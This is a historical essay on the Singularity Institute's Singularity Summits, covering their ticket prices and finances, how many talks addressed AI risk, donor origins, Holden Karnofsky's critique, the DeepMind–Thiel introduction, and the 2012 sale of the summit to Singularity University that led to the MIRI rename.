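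For 2008, Thiel and Cartmell promised to add two dollars for every dollar spent on tickets, so a $100 ticket would have brought in $300. Such a match gives people a reason to buy, but it increases the institute's income only if the two men would otherwise have given less. The hall also limited how much the match could raise, since *Singularity Summit 2008 (registration open)* (Klein, 2008) gives the maximum number of registrations as 500.

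Klein listed 15 partners, six of which had ties to people on the announced programme. These included Kurzweil's website, Thiel's hedge fund, Goertzel's company and the magazine whose editor moderated the debate with Horgan. Cartmell's holding company was also a partner. The list doesn't show how much cash any partner gave, and a magazine or a small nonprofit may have offered only publicity. Three years later the institute still had "Gain corporate sponsors" on its to-do list.

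### The price of a seat

In 2010 a ticket cost $485 until 1 July, $585 for the rest of July and $685 afterwards (McCabe, 2010, *Singularity Summit 2010 in San Francisco to Explore Intelligence Augmentation*). Students got $100 off, and anyone could get a further $100 off for each full-price buyer they recruited. A student who recruited four buyers before July could therefore attend for free, and the institute would have received $1,940 for the five seats, or $388 each.

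That year's programme income of $158,891 equals about 328 tickets at the early price, or 413 at the early student price, and the ballroom had 1,100 seats. Discounts can't easily explain such a low figure. The room may have been far from full, and speakers, staff and journalists presumably got in free. The institute may also have recorded part of the ticket money as donations.

McCabe told buyers that a ticket was "a tax-deductible donation" and that almost all of it would support research and academic work. Both claims are doubtful. American taxpayers can normally deduct only the part of a payment that exceeds the value of what they get in return, and these buyers got a two-day conference. The summit also cost nearly as much to run as it brought in, so little can have been left for research and academic work.

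The price bothered LessWrong readers more than the wording did. In 2011 the institute offered them $100 off the $585 ticket. One reader replied that even $485 was too much to persuade their family to attend. The reader added that a weekend at a fan convention such as Comic-Con usually cost less than $100, and that a seemingly similar conference for sceptics charged $65.

The institute replied that it had better-known speakers than the smaller events and, unlike Comic-Con, few corporate sponsors or paid booths. Booths can bring in a lot of money. One commenter recalled about 100 dealers at an anime convention renting about three spaces each at $750 per space, or about $225,000 in total. That is more than the summit's programme income in 2010, although the commenter thought most of it went on running the dealers' room. Another reader suggested renting space at the summit to makers of longevity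 supplements and wearable computers. This might have lowered the ticket price, but supplement stalls would have done little to help the conference look scientifically respectable, as it was trying to do.

The comparison with fan conventions was also slightly unfair, because conventions usually aim only to cover their costs, while the institute hoped to make money. Some of its audience could pay. An extra $100 is unlikely to deter hedge fund managers who fly in from London for a weekend. But a high price keeps out students and other young people, whom the institute most needed if it wanted to recruit researchers.

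It is unclear how much of the money went to speakers. Some readers assumed that all speakers received a fee, and others didn't know. *SIAI*, whose reviewer also didn't know what the Singularity Institute spent on "food and fancy tablecloths", advised it to itemise its programme expenses. The institute said in 2011 that its record of prestigious speakers made it easier to recruit popular new ones.

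### Running the event

Amy Willey took over production of the summit in 2010, soon after she discovered the embezzlement. The institute reported a theft of $118,803 for 2009, nearly a fifth of the $631,794 it received from all sources that year. It pressed criminal charges, and board members began checking its bank transactions themselves.

Programme income rose by 86 per cent between Willey's first summit and her third, though there is no sign that the audience grew. Higher prices and fewer free seats could explain much of the increase, as could fees from the rationality courses. In its 2011 plan, the institute still wanted lines of credit to get through the "recurring cash-flow pinches" caused by paying staff and renting event spaces.

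The summit had offshoots in Melbourne in 2010, 2011 and 2012. Wikipedia's *Singularity Summit* names David Chalmers among the speakers. The institute planned to improve and expand its events outside the United States, such as those in Australia, but only if they could run at a profit.

In February 2011 the institute's staff told Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell that the main summit was "(slightly) revenue-positive". They put the institute's total expenses at around $500,000 a year and its income at $500,000 to $700,000, of which Thiel had given $250,000. According to ProPublica, the institute spent $644,669 in 2010.

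The gap probably comes from the summit. Karnofsky's notes list salaries of $226,000 a year and a fellowship programme costing $15,000 a month, which together make $406,000. The staff seem to have left the summit out of their total because it paid for itself. If so, it cost roughly

$644,669 − $500,000 ≈ $145,000

and made a surplus of about $14,000 on its income of $158,891. This is only a rough check, since a 10 per cent error in the staff's estimate would change the result by $50,000. But it fits the word "slightly". It also fits the claim in *SIAI* of a first surplus in 2010, which the reviewer made before the tax return for that year was available and so presumably heard from the institute.

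A surplus of $14,000 would have paid Willey's salary of about $50,000 for about three and a half months. Producing a conference for hundreds of people could easily take that long, so the summit may have lost money once you count her time. Thiel's $250,000 was about 18 times the surplus.

Ordinary fundraising could also bring in as much as the whole conference. In July 2012 the institute raised $300,000, half of it from donors who had promised to match the rest, according to MIRI's *August 2012 Newsletter* (2012). This didn't require renting a venue, and it raised slightly more than the institute's programme income for the year.

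### Gifts that tickets replaced

The reviewer in *SIAI* argued that because the summit covered its costs, the people it persuaded to help had cost effectively nothing to recruit. The institute later gave a reason to doubt this when Luke Muehlhauser wrote, in MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014), that some supporters had bought summit tickets instead of donating, or had donated less because they had bought a ticket.

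This is plausible because people often have a rough idea of how much they can spend on a cause each year. The newsletter of August 2012 profiled Robin Powell, who had given $200 a month since 2004 and sometimes had to rework his budget to keep it up. A $635 ticket would have cost more than he gave in three months. The institute also made the substitution more natural by calling the ticket a donation, and in 2010 it offered a discount to people who had given at least $1,000.

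A donation of $485 leaves the institute with nearly all of the $485, while most of a $485 ticket goes on the conference. The summit's full effect on the institute's funds was therefore

income from tickets and sponsors − running costs − gifts lost + gifts gained

The first two terms give a surplus of about $14,000 for 2010. That surplus would disappear if 29 attendees would otherwise have donated the price of an early ticket. One new donor who gave as much as Thiel would make up for hundreds of such losses, but most of the larger donors MIRI later surveyed had first come across it through Yudkowsky's writing.

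The accounts give some idea of whether donations fell as ticket sales rose:

| Year | Donations | Programme income | Total expenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $756,002 | $158,891 | $644,669 |
| 2011 | $664,211 | $282,134 | $955,744 |
| 2012 | $1,006,055 | $295,086 | $1,314,099 |
| 2013 | $1,329,419 | $1,203 | $702,093 |

In 2011 donations fell by about $92,000 while programme income rose by $123,000. People may have bought tickets instead of donating, but the institute depended on so few donors that one of them giving less could also have caused the fall. In 2012 both donations and programme income rose. In 2013, with no summit, donations rose by another $323,000, slightly more than the programme income the institute had lost.

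A single gift could account for that last comparison, which otherwise looks like strong evidence that ticket sales displaced donations. MIRI reported that its fundraising grew by about 75 per cent in the year from March 2013. The total included $525,000 in cryptocurrency from Jed McCaleb, who had developed the Ripple payment system. Without that gift, the growth would have been under 20 per cent. The Center for Applied Rationality had also become independent by then and taken some of the institute's donors with it, which would have hidden part of any recovery in gifts. Muehlhauser warned that the institute had changed too much for the years to be comparable, so it remains unknown how many donations were lost to ticket sales.

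## Did the summits help the work on AI risk?

In its strategic plan of August 2011, the Singularity Institute gave better reasons for holding the summit than a surplus of about $14,000. It wrote that the summit spread its core message, raised funds and sometimes brought "new top-level researchers" to problems related to AI. The plan had three strategies: solve research problems in Friendly AI, gather people and money for that work, and run the institute better. The summit came first under the second strategy. On this theory, the summit helped only indirectly, if people who attended or watched the recordings went on to do the research, pay for it or persuade somebody else to.

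*SIAI*, a review by a prospective donor, suggested that the summits had another benefit, because favourable press coverage would make AI risk a safer subject for experts who might avoid it for fear of looking foolish. The reviewer thought the summits were very good value but admitted that conferences are hard to evaluate, because so many of the benefits come later and elsewhere.

### How many talks were about the danger

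MIRI's list has 148 recordings, including panels and opening remarks. In the table below, a recording is a clear case if its title, or an account of it, shows that it was mainly about the danger of advanced AI or how to control it. A recording is a borderline case if it covered that subject among several others, or if its title doesn't make clear whether that was its main subject.

| Year | Recordings | Clear cases | Borderline cases | Share, clear only | Share with borderline |
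|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 15 | Bostrom | More, Peterson, Yudkowsky | 7% | 27% |
| 2007 | 25 | Hall, Omohundro, Yudkowsky | Brooks, Harper, Hughes, Wallach | 12% | 28% |
| 2008 | 15 | None | Brain, Miller | 0% | 13% |
| 2009 | 31 | Salamon (opening talk) | Chalmers, Goertzel, Salamon (closing talk), Yudkowsky | 3% | 16% |
| 2010 | 21 | David Hanson | None | 5% | 5% |
| 2011 | 24 | Yudkowsky | Brin, Tallinn | 4% | 13% |
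| 2012 | 17 | Muehlhauser | Armstrong, Vinge | 6% | 18% |
| All | 148 | 8 | 17 | 5% | 17% |

Some of these talks could be classified differently. Bostrom's counts because of its title, "Artificial Intelligence and existential risks", although he spent most of it on existential risk in general. Chalmers divided his time between whether an intelligence explosion would happen, how to contain it and how people might join it. Marshall Brain spoke about mass unemployment, which is a danger, but not the one the institute was worried about. Armstrong asked when AI would arrive, which affects how long people have to prepare. "Who's Afraid of First Movers?" (Vinge, 2012) is the last borderline case, because its title suggests a race but doesn't specify the goal.

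A stricter or more generous judge would change several rows, but the danger would still be the main subject of between one recording in 19 and one in six. Clear cases also fell from 10 per cent of the recordings from the first two summits to less than 4 per cent of those from the last five, while the institute's stated purpose was moving towards safety. From 2008 onwards, the institute's own staff gave three of the four talks that were clear cases, and the roboticist David Hanson gave the other, so the summits did not produce a growing number of outsiders willing to give such talks.

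The best defence of the programme is that hardly anyone would have bought a ticket to two days of talks about risk. People who came for the robots or the longevity research might still hear Salamon, who opened the 2009 summit before an audience of 800 or 900. In 2013, when there was no summit, the institute's staff gave general talks about controlling superintelligence at two universities, three technology companies and a conference on effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. MIRI's rough attendance figures for these talks add up to 195. One summit talk could reach four times as many people in half an hour. *SIAI* also says the recordings had hundreds of thousands of online viewers, though that figure doesn't show how many of them watched a talk about risk.

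Who was in the audience seems to have mattered more than its size. MIRI knew of donations from its talks to about 50 people at the effective altruism conference. It had no specific evidence that its other talks had achieved anything beyond keeping in touch with existing supporters. Its explanation was that direct appeals about superintelligence attract people with an "interest in future technology", who do not necessarily reason well. Yudkowsky had found this in the institute's early years, before most of the summits, and turned to writing about rationality instead. MIRI did not test this explanation on summit audiences, but a conference with "Singularity" in its name would attract such people.

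### Where the donors came from

MIRI asked nearly everyone who gave it more than $3,000 in 2013 how they had first come across it. About 35 people replied. Twenty-one had found it through Yudkowsky's posts on LessWrong or the blog Overcoming Bias, and another four through his online novel, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. His writing therefore introduced about 70 per cent of the donors who replied. The remaining ten or so came by other routes, so the summits introduced fewer than a third at most.

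The survey has serious limits as a measure of the summits' influence. MIRI conducted it after the sale, when it was focusing on mathematical research, and about half of the respondents mentioned that research as a reason for giving. Donors who had mainly liked the conferences might already have left. MIRI also asked donors about their first contact with it, but someone who found it through a blog post in 2008 might have decided to give only after meeting its staff at a summit in 2010.

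The survey also counted people, although a few donors gave most of the money. MIRI received about $1.66 million in the year from March 2013, more than half of it from Jed McCaleb, Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn. One rich donor recruited at a summit could have given more than all the others in the survey combined. Thiel was probably not recruited that way, since he was matching gifts to the institute before the first summit. He also kept giving after the sale of the summit, with $250,000 in the following year, the same amount that the staff had reported for the year before February 2011.

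The summits probably helped in at least one case. In *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, Muehlhauser (2012) named Tomer Kagan, who became a donor and a board member, as someone the summit had brought in. But the conference also used money and staff time. Muehlhauser (2012) appealed for $300,000 that summer to fund research and to "stage the upcoming Singularity Summit". According to *A brief summary of recent happenings at the Singularity*, the institute had seven staff after the 2011 summit, and two of them, Willey and Muehlhauser, seem to have been working to expand it.

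### Chalmers, Omohundro and Miller

In its plan, the institute named three speakers who had "gone on to produce important work" relevant to its mission. David Chalmers is the strongest case, because his paper on the singularity grew out of the invitation to speak in 2009. By 2012 Muehlhauser was sending sceptics to Chalmers's later reply for quick answers to their objections, so the institute had gained a famous philosopher's defence of its ideas for roughly the cost of a speaker. The summit probably led Chalmers to write the paper, or at least to write it years earlier, though it didn't give him the idea. He did not make AI risk his main subject afterwards.

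Stephen Omohundro fits the description less well. His 2007 talk contained most of the argument about drives that he published the next year, so he had done much of the important work before the summit. The summit gave him an audience and perhaps a deadline. The work did matter. Muehlhauser pointed out in 2012 that the leading AI textbook discussed Omohundro and Yudkowsky but not "machine ethics", a much larger academic field.

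The economist James Miller spoke in 2008 on "Societal reactions to the Singularity". His book *Singularity Rising* came out in October 2012, 14 months after the institute praised him. The response in San Jose may have encouraged him, but he was evidently already thinking about the subject when the organisers invited him. In inviting Omohundro and Miller, the organisers mostly recognised people who were already interested.

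The same caution applies to speakers who might be added to the list for their later work. Christopher Olah spoke in 2012 and became a leading researcher on how neural networks work internally, but he had come as a Thiel Fellow and talked about technological trends. Speaking at a conference before doing important work is weak evidence that the conference led to it. The list also leaves out any audience members who changed careers, who would be much harder to trace than famous speakers.

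### Karnofsky and the missing endorsements

Holden Karnofsky was almost an ideal person for the summit to win over. He and a colleague ran GiveWell, which advised donors, and he thought that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame people laughed them off. In June 2010 he wrote on GiveWell's blog that he did not consider the institute a strong opportunity for donors but would attend that year's summit to learn more. Twelve days after it ended, he wrote that he had discussed many ideas for directly reducing existential risk and was not convinced that any of them was better than ordinary charitable work.

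As part of his case against the institute, Karnofsky told its staff in February 2011 that many impressive people were loosely connected with it, for example by speaking at the summit, but that few explicitly endorsed its mission or its ability to carry it out. The staff replied that some did, and named Thiel and Tallinn as the biggest two. Tallinn had spent several days in the Bay Area looking for somebody with a good rebuttal of the institute's ideas, and became a donor after finding nobody.

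Karnofsky knew about Thiel but not about Tallinn, and said a conversation with Tallinn might change his mind. They spoke in May and published an edited transcript (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). Tallinn said the institute's most important contribution, "by far", was pointing out the problem of Friendly AI in the first place. He valued the summit as a place to discuss and spread such ideas. But when Karnofsky asked whether he would rather see the institute raise awareness or build tools to make AI safer, he said tools were clearly more valuable.

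Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was also on the call. Tallinn had compared the institute's work to defusing a bomb. Amodei thought the idea of friendly and unfriendly AI was so vague that it might not apply to what happened, and that the actions people associate with defusing the bomb might be the most likely to set it off. This objection is a problem for the institute's whole theory of how its work helps, since spreading a message helps only if the message is roughly right.

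A year later Karnofsky (2012) made a similar objection in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He argued that the institute assumed advanced AI would be an agent that acts to achieve goals, when it could be a tool, like Google Maps, that works out a route and leaves the driver to decide. He thought tools were much safer and that the institute was encouraging people to build agents. If he was right, the summits would have done more harm the better they spread the institute's ideas. Muehlhauser answered that people would have strong incentives to build agents because they are powerful, so even if six careful teams built tools, a seventh could still destroy the world by building an agent. Companies have since worked hard to turn chatbots into agents, which supports his point about incentives.

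Karnofsky also returned to the endorsements from Thiel and Kurzweil, whom people had pointed to as impressive supporters. He had watched both speak at summits and got the impression that they disagreed with the institute. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, which is hard to reconcile with the view that AGI will be catastrophic by default. Kurzweil seemed to think that safety came from transparency and strong institutions. Karnofsky agreed with what he had heard both of them say, and preferred their views to the institute's.

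In his reply, Muehlhauser conceded that the complaint about endorsements was generally true and said that, to his knowledge, the institute hadn't tried very hard to get them. If he was right, a donor can infer little about the speakers' views from the lack of endorsements, because an institute that rarely asks will have few whether its arguments are good or bad. But it is odd that the institute did not try harder to get support from the well-known people it had spent six years bringing to its conference.

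Karnofsky also complained that the institute spent most of its time on things other than AI or the theory of Friendliness. Muehlhauser defended this as movement-building. He argued that a proper research team would need at least a few million dollars a year and a pool of brilliant mathematicians who cared about AI risk, and he credited LessWrong, the Harry Potter novel and the summit with producing interest and money. Karnofsky answered that he had enjoyed all three but did not consider them sufficient evidence that the institute was exceptional.

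Some of the institute's own supporters were impatient too. Six days after his reply, Muehlhauser wrote in *Revisiting SI's 2011 strategic plan* that supporters were "understandably" anxious to see a shift from movement-building to research, and that he had been fighting for one since he became executive director. He still promised that the 2012 summit would be more fun and more professional than any before it. By that December, the Singularity Institute was describing its first 12 years as largely movement-building.

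Karnofsky's critique became the most-upvoted article LessWrong had ever had, according to Alignment Forum's *Holden Karnofsky*. He later ran Open Philanthropy, which became one of the largest funders of AI safety research, and left in April 2024 to work on AI risks himself. The summits had reached someone who later became very important to work on AI risk, but by 2012 they had not persuaded him to support the institute.

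### The link with Kurzweil

Many people thought the summits were Kurzweil's. In September 2009, Weird Things (2009) printed a complaint from Michael Vassar that an earlier post had wrongly given readers the idea that one of Kurzweil's organisations put on the summit and that the organisers were "selling advice on how to be immortal". Vassar was right about who ran the event, but the mistake was easy to make because, as the blogger pointed out in reply, Kurzweil sat on the institute's board.

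This mattered because Kurzweil left people with a different impression of the danger. In 2013 a Scientific American reviewer welcomed *Our Final Invention*, James Barrat's book about AI risk, as a counterpoint to Kurzweil. The reviewer granted that Kurzweil acknowledged the risks but found his overall tone dangerously optimistic, because it suggested that people should press ahead with AGI. The reviewer was discussing Kurzweil's books, but at the summits he spoke under the institute's name, and a newcomer could reasonably assume that the hosts agreed with their star speaker.

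The name was a related problem. In the comments on *Singularity PR Dupes?*, Robin Hanson's Overcoming Bias post about the summit's publicity, one commenter asked whether the institute should rename the event the "Intelligence Explosion Expo". Another replied that it would have been better never to have got into the mess, and called the word "Singularity" dopey.

Others in the same discussion thought Hanson should be grateful. They argued that futurism had low status and that a conference full of eminent people raised it for everyone in the field, including him. A commenter who spoke for the organisers on Overcoming Bias also defended gaining credibility by association with high-status people. On this view, the organisers needed Kurzweil's fame to get a hearing. A little-known institute explaining why AI might kill people would probably not have filled a large auditorium in 2006, and TIME's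 article about the 2010 summit, which did mention the danger, is unlikely to have been written without him.

The defence works for attention but less well for credibility, because a famous guest lends his reputation to the event, and listeners then take his opinions for its message. The institute could have limited the damage by having somebody answer Kurzweil on stage each year about safety. It came closest in 2007, when Yudkowsky, Hughes and Peterson joined him in a discussion. Horgan debated him in 2008, but about whether the singularity was coming. Otherwise, warnings and optimism mostly appeared in separate talks, and the audience had to notice the conflict for itself.

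### Bringing AGI's builders and investors together

Two days after the 2010 summit, a reader of GiveWell's blog named Ian Turner asked what would happen if a charity tried to reduce existential risk and instead caused the end of life. He was making a general point, but Hassabis and Legg, two of DeepMind's founders, had just spoken at the summit, and Hassabis had used the trip to approach Thiel, who became their main early investor.

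In the 2011 plan, Vassar advertised the institute as a "networking center" for scientists, entrepreneurs and investors. Six of the talks on MIRI's list mention building AGI in their titles, and three mention Friendly AI. Barney Pell's 2007 talk covered the "Architecture, Development, and Funding" of general intelligence. The staff were far more careful with their own research, and told Karnofsky in February 2011 that publishing knowledge useful for building AGI could be dangerous and "work directly against our mission". But an introduction to a willing investor may speed up AGI more than a technical paper does.

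How much the introduction mattered depends on what Hassabis would have done without it. In an interview summarised by Shortform (2026), his biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, said that most people regarded AI as a dead end when Luke Nosek, of Thiel's investment firm Founders Fund, championed the company. If so, other investors would have been hard to find, and the summit mattered more. But Hassabis had spent a year trying to reach Thiel and would presumably have kept trying. AI was also advancing without him, as the Toronto team's ImageNet win in 2012 showed.

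DeepMind also affected its competitors. Google bought it in 2014, and the founders of OpenAI set up their own laboratory the next year partly because they did not want Google to build AGI first. A small push in 2010 could therefore have had a large effect, although nobody can say how many months it was worth. To see what is at stake, suppose that each extra year of preparation would lower the chance of a disaster by one percentage point, and that the summits brought AGI forward by one month. The chance of disaster then rises by a twelfth of a point. By Salamon's method of 2009, with 7 billion lives at risk, that is an expected loss of about 5.8 million:

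0.01 × 1/12 × 7,000,000,000 ≈ 5,800,000

The summits did more good than harm only if everything else they achieved saves at least that many lives. The numbers are invented, and the same arithmetic would make recruiting one good researcher at a summit look just as important.

Tallinn's remarks to Karnofsky suggest the best defence of the summits. He said the world needed many more safety-conscious research groups, "be they commercial or not", and that he knew of only two to five. If somebody was going to build AGI anyway, it was better for the builders to have heard the warning. Emerson had argued much the same in 2006. DeepMind's founders had heard the warning. Legg told an interviewer in 2011 that AI was his number one risk for the century, and the company later employed a substantial safety team.

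This defence assumes that a careful company stays careful once it has rivals, and that its head start doesn't bring those rivals in sooner. The founding of OpenAI is evidence against the second assumption. The defence also requires that the institute judged which builders were careful before putting them on a programme with investors, and there is little sign that it did. In his July 2012 reply to Karnofsky, Muehlhauser quoted Yudkowsky's remark that Hassabis had raised several million dollars in venture capital. He used it to show that serious AGI researchers did not see tool AI as the obvious answer, and did not say where Hassabis had gone to find the investor.

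## The sale to Singularity University in December 2012

When Muehlhauser answered Karnofsky in July 2012, the Singularity Institute already had a potential buyer for the summit. Singularity University had approached the institute in late 2011, according to MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013), and the institute decided in mid-2012 to negotiate. The deal closed that December, so the last summit took place during the negotiations.

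### The buyer

Kurzweil had announced the university in February 2009 at TED, a conference in California. Diamandis, who promoted private space flight, got the idea from reading *The Singularity Is Near*, according to Scientific American's *Singularity University*. Students would spend nine weeks on a NASA campus in Silicon Valley, learning how fast-improving technologies could help with problems such as poverty and disease. The founders expected about 40 students in the first session and hoped for 120 the next summer. Forty students paying the full $25,000 would bring in $1 million, well over the institute's income that year.

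Other people besides journalists confused the two organisations. One LessWrong reader stayed with a friend who claimed to know many people at the Singularity Institute, but the reader didn't recognise the names because the friend meant Singularity University. The confusion continued after the sale. Someone at the institute explained the sale to a man who then emailed to offer a product, "now that you have acquired the Singularity Summit".

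Muehlhauser was more worried about a case in which the confusion had kept the institute's work from being considered. A potential supporter had sent the institute's summary of its work to an AI researcher and asked if it was serious. The researcher replied with a critique of Kurzweil's technology curves, which the summary didn't mention. In 2012 Muehlhauser told this story to LessWrong readers and asked them to suggest new names for the institute, though he said it would almost certainly not change its name within the next year.

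### The terms and the price

On 6 December 2012, Singularity University (2012) announced that it had acquired the summit and would acquire the Singularity Institute brand and the domain singularity.org. The institute would continue under a new name and co-produce the summit "in some succeeding years". The institute had moved its website to singularity.org only that July.

Neither side announced the price, but the institute's tax returns, as summarised by ProPublica, give some idea of it. They show nothing from asset sales in 2010 or 2011, then $332,324 in 2012 and $365,806 in 2013. The summary doesn't name the assets, but the institute earned only $11 from investments in 2011, so it probably had little else to sell in 2012.

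The 2013 figure could include a second instalment, but some of it may come from cryptocurrency. Jed McCaleb's gift of $525,000 was in XRP, the currency of his Ripple system. By late March 2014, MIRI had sold about a quarter of it for roughly $227,000. That quarter had been worth about $131,000 when McCaleb gave it. The returns show gains and losses, not total proceeds, so these sales would account for at most about

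$227,000 − $131,000 = $96,000

The university paid about $600,000 if everything else came from it, or about $330,000 if only the 2012 figure did. Even the lower price is more than 20 times the summit's surplus in 2010. The university also bought a name and a web address, which may have been worth more to it than the conference.

Most of the money went into a separate fund for a Friendly AI team, and the Singularity Institute told donors that this fund would not pay for daily operations. Even $600,000 would have lasted only a few months at the cost Muehlhauser estimated for a proper team.

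### Why they made the deal

Singularity University wanted a larger event built around the subjects it already taught. It listed eight tracks, including biotechnology, energy, entrepreneurship, design, and a combined track for AI and robotics. Rob Nail, the university's chief executive, expected the summit to help expand its global network.

In the university's press release, Muehlhauser explained the sale by saying that the meaning of "Singularity" had broadened since the institute began studying self-improving AI in 2000. He gave donors a different reason, that movement-building had produced enough supporters and potential researchers to say "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research."

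Singularity University made the first approach to MIRI about the sale, and MIRI later wrote that it would have kept running the summit if the sale had fallen through. MIRI evidently still thought the summit was worth holding, but worth less to it than the university would pay.

The institute was also losing the people who knew how to run the summit. Michael Vassar had resigned as its head more than a year earlier to join the company Panacea Research, though he stayed on the board. Amy Willey got married towards the end of 2012, moved to Michigan, and left the institute after the sale. In its newsletter, MIRI gave them most of the credit for building up the summit, and called the sale "the non-profit equivalent of a successful exit", as when founders sell their start-up. The newsletter did not mention Tyler Emerson, who had organised the first summit. It also suggested that Vassar's most important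 contribution might be the groups of supporters he had helped to start in New York and the Bay Area.

### Choosing a new name

On 30 January 2013 the institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Muehlhauser's list of possible names had included "The I. J. Good Institute", which one LessWrong reader dismissed as a tribute to "some guy who wrote a paper in 1965", and "The Center for AI Safety", which many LessWrong readers liked.

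The institute's market research pointed towards a blander name. Researchers said they could feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or "partisan" name, and they warned that an organisation's work can change. MIRI cited the Santa Fe Institute and the Stanford AI Laboratory as examples of successful vague names.

Most of the LessWrong comments were friendly, but some supporters had doubts. One was not sure whether the confusion with the university was a real problem, or whether the change was worth whatever the university had paid. Another called the name adequate but "not especially inspiring". A third looked up "Miri" and found a *Star Trek* episode about a planet where a disaster has killed everyone except the children, who refuse to believe they are in danger too. Someone from the institute replied that they had not known about the episode.

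The most serious objection to the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute was that it could belong to any AI laboratory, and a stranger might well assume that the institute was trying to build machine intelligence as fast as possible. The name at least didn't prevent the institute from finding readers. Its new website, intelligence.org, averaged 28,613 visitors a month in 2013, about twice as many as singularity.org had drawn, though the site also had new material.

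### "The Singularity Wars"

That objection came from Joshua Fox, who otherwise liked the name. In *The Singularity Wars* (2013), published on LessWrong two weeks after the change, he described the two organisations' contest over the word "Singularity". Despite the title, he began by saying there had been no wars. He had expected a stupid squabble, but one side had bought the word from the other, an outcome he greeted with "Coase rules!"

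The economist Ronald Coase argued that if people can bargain easily, a right will end up with whoever values it most, regardless of who had it first. The sale fits this argument unusually well. The university's identity depended on the word "Singularity", so it paid the institute to give up the name. The institute had already considered dropping it without payment, and Muehlhauser suspected that the word was driving away the people the institute most wanted to reach.

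Fox also claimed that the university had little to do with the singularity, even as Kurzweil defined it, because it mostly taught about the next generation of gadgets. Yudkowsky called this "technoyay".

Muehlhauser replied in the comments that the university would dispute this. Kurzweil sees the singularity as the result of a long acceleration, and the university was helping people contribute to it. Fox accepted this "to some extent", but said that the courses dealt with the slow part of the curve. The university taught the core claim of Accelerating Change, one of Yudkowsky's three schools, and left most of the school's strong claim to Kurzweil's books.

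Muehlhauser also corrected Fox's account of Kurzweil's role. Fox had written that Kurzweil was on the institute's board from 2007 to 2010. Muehlhauser had looked at the minutes, and as far as he could tell, Emerson and Kurzweil had misunderstood each other, and Kurzweil didn't know he was on the board for most of that time. He thought Kurzweil had attended one meeting at most, but noted that he had not been there himself. If he was right, Kurzweil's board seat was almost no evidence that he spoke for the institute, though outsiders took it as a sign that he did.

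A donor who posted as Larks was delighted by the sale. Larks had found it bizarre that the institute gave stage time to people who disagreed with it, and expected to donate more now that it had stopped.

### What the university did with the summit

The co-produced summits seem never to have happened. Singularity University held none with MIRI in 2013 and had not scheduled the next one by early 2014, when MIRI still expected to help with summits for a couple of years. MIRI's list of recordings ends in 2012.

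The university instead built up conferences for particular industries, such as Exponential Medicine and Exponential Finance, and held summits abroad with local partners. From 2016 it also ran a Global Summit in San Francisco. These events suited its students and corporate clients, who wanted to know how new technology would affect their businesses. An annual debate about whether machines would surpass people, and what might go wrong if they did, did not obviously fit that interest.

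Singularity University became a for-profit company in 2013. In 2018 it announced it was raising $32 million from investors, more than 50 times the most it is likely to have paid for the summit. Some of the faculty complained that year about its focus on profit, according to Wikipedia's article *Singularity Group*. In 2019 it moved from the NASA site to an office in Santa Clara, added franchises in Brazil and Australia, and bought the technology news site Futurism, which it sold two years later.

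The company still exists in 2026, and so does the name it bought. It held a Singularity Summit Spain in Madrid in November 2024.

### The institute after the summits

The newsletter that told supporters about the sale also reported that Bill Hibbard had won the institute's $1,000 prize for a paper on avoiding unintended behaviour in AI. Hibbard, by then one of the institute's research associates, had complained before the first summit that none of its speakers would call for regulation.

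The promised change to research did happen. In *Greetings from the Executive Director* (Muehlhauser, 2013), written that July, Muehlhauser counted six new research papers since the start of the year. One of them, "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic", grew out of the institute's mathematics workshop of November 2012. It concerns an old limit on what a formal system can say about itself. Alfred Tarski had shown in the 1930s that a consistent system rich enough for arithmetic cannot define which of its own sentences are true. The paper replaces truth with probability. If P(φ) is the probability that the system gives to a sentence φ, then there is a consistent way to assign probabilities so that

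if *a* < P(φ) < *b*, then P(*a* < P(φ) < *b*) = 1

If the probability the system assigns to a statement lies between two numbers, the system assigns probability 1 to that fact. It can therefore determine its own probabilities to any finite precision, but not exactly. This was progress on self-reference, but it did not solve the problem Yudkowsky had raised in 2011 of how an AI could trust a successor.

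By the spring of 2014 the institute had three full-time researchers on Friendly AI. About 25 people had done well at its workshops and wanted to come back, and the institute had about 40 other promising applicants. These numbers support Muehlhauser's claim that enough potential researchers existed, but they don't show how many had attended a summit. MIRI described its core goal since early 2013 as helping to create a new field of research, and left much of the public work to other groups.

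The change also helped persuade at least one sceptic, Karnofsky. His Open Philanthropy described the early institute as mainly a communicator of AI safety problems and the later one as a centre for highly theoretical research. Open Philanthropy became one of the institute's largest donors. The research alone may not explain the donations, because much else had changed by then, including the publication of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014.

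In 2020 the institute told supporters that its main research programme of the previous few years had largely failed. Meanwhile, AI companies were training ever larger neural networks, whose inner workings had little in common with the systems the institute's mathematicians studied. In March 2023 Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that governments should shut down the development of more powerful AI everywhere. In January 2024 the institute announced that it would now put policy and public communication first. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers that calls for an international ban.

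The institute had returned to movement-building a decade after declaring that work done. This time it did not share a stage with optimists, and it asked for something much stricter than the regulation Hibbard had wanted in 2006. It could afford the campaign mainly because of cryptocurrency. According to ProPublica, it received $25.8 million in contributions in 2021. In 2024 it received only $595,907, less than in 2010, when it was still selling summit tickets, but it spent $6.5 million, about ten times its 2010 spending.
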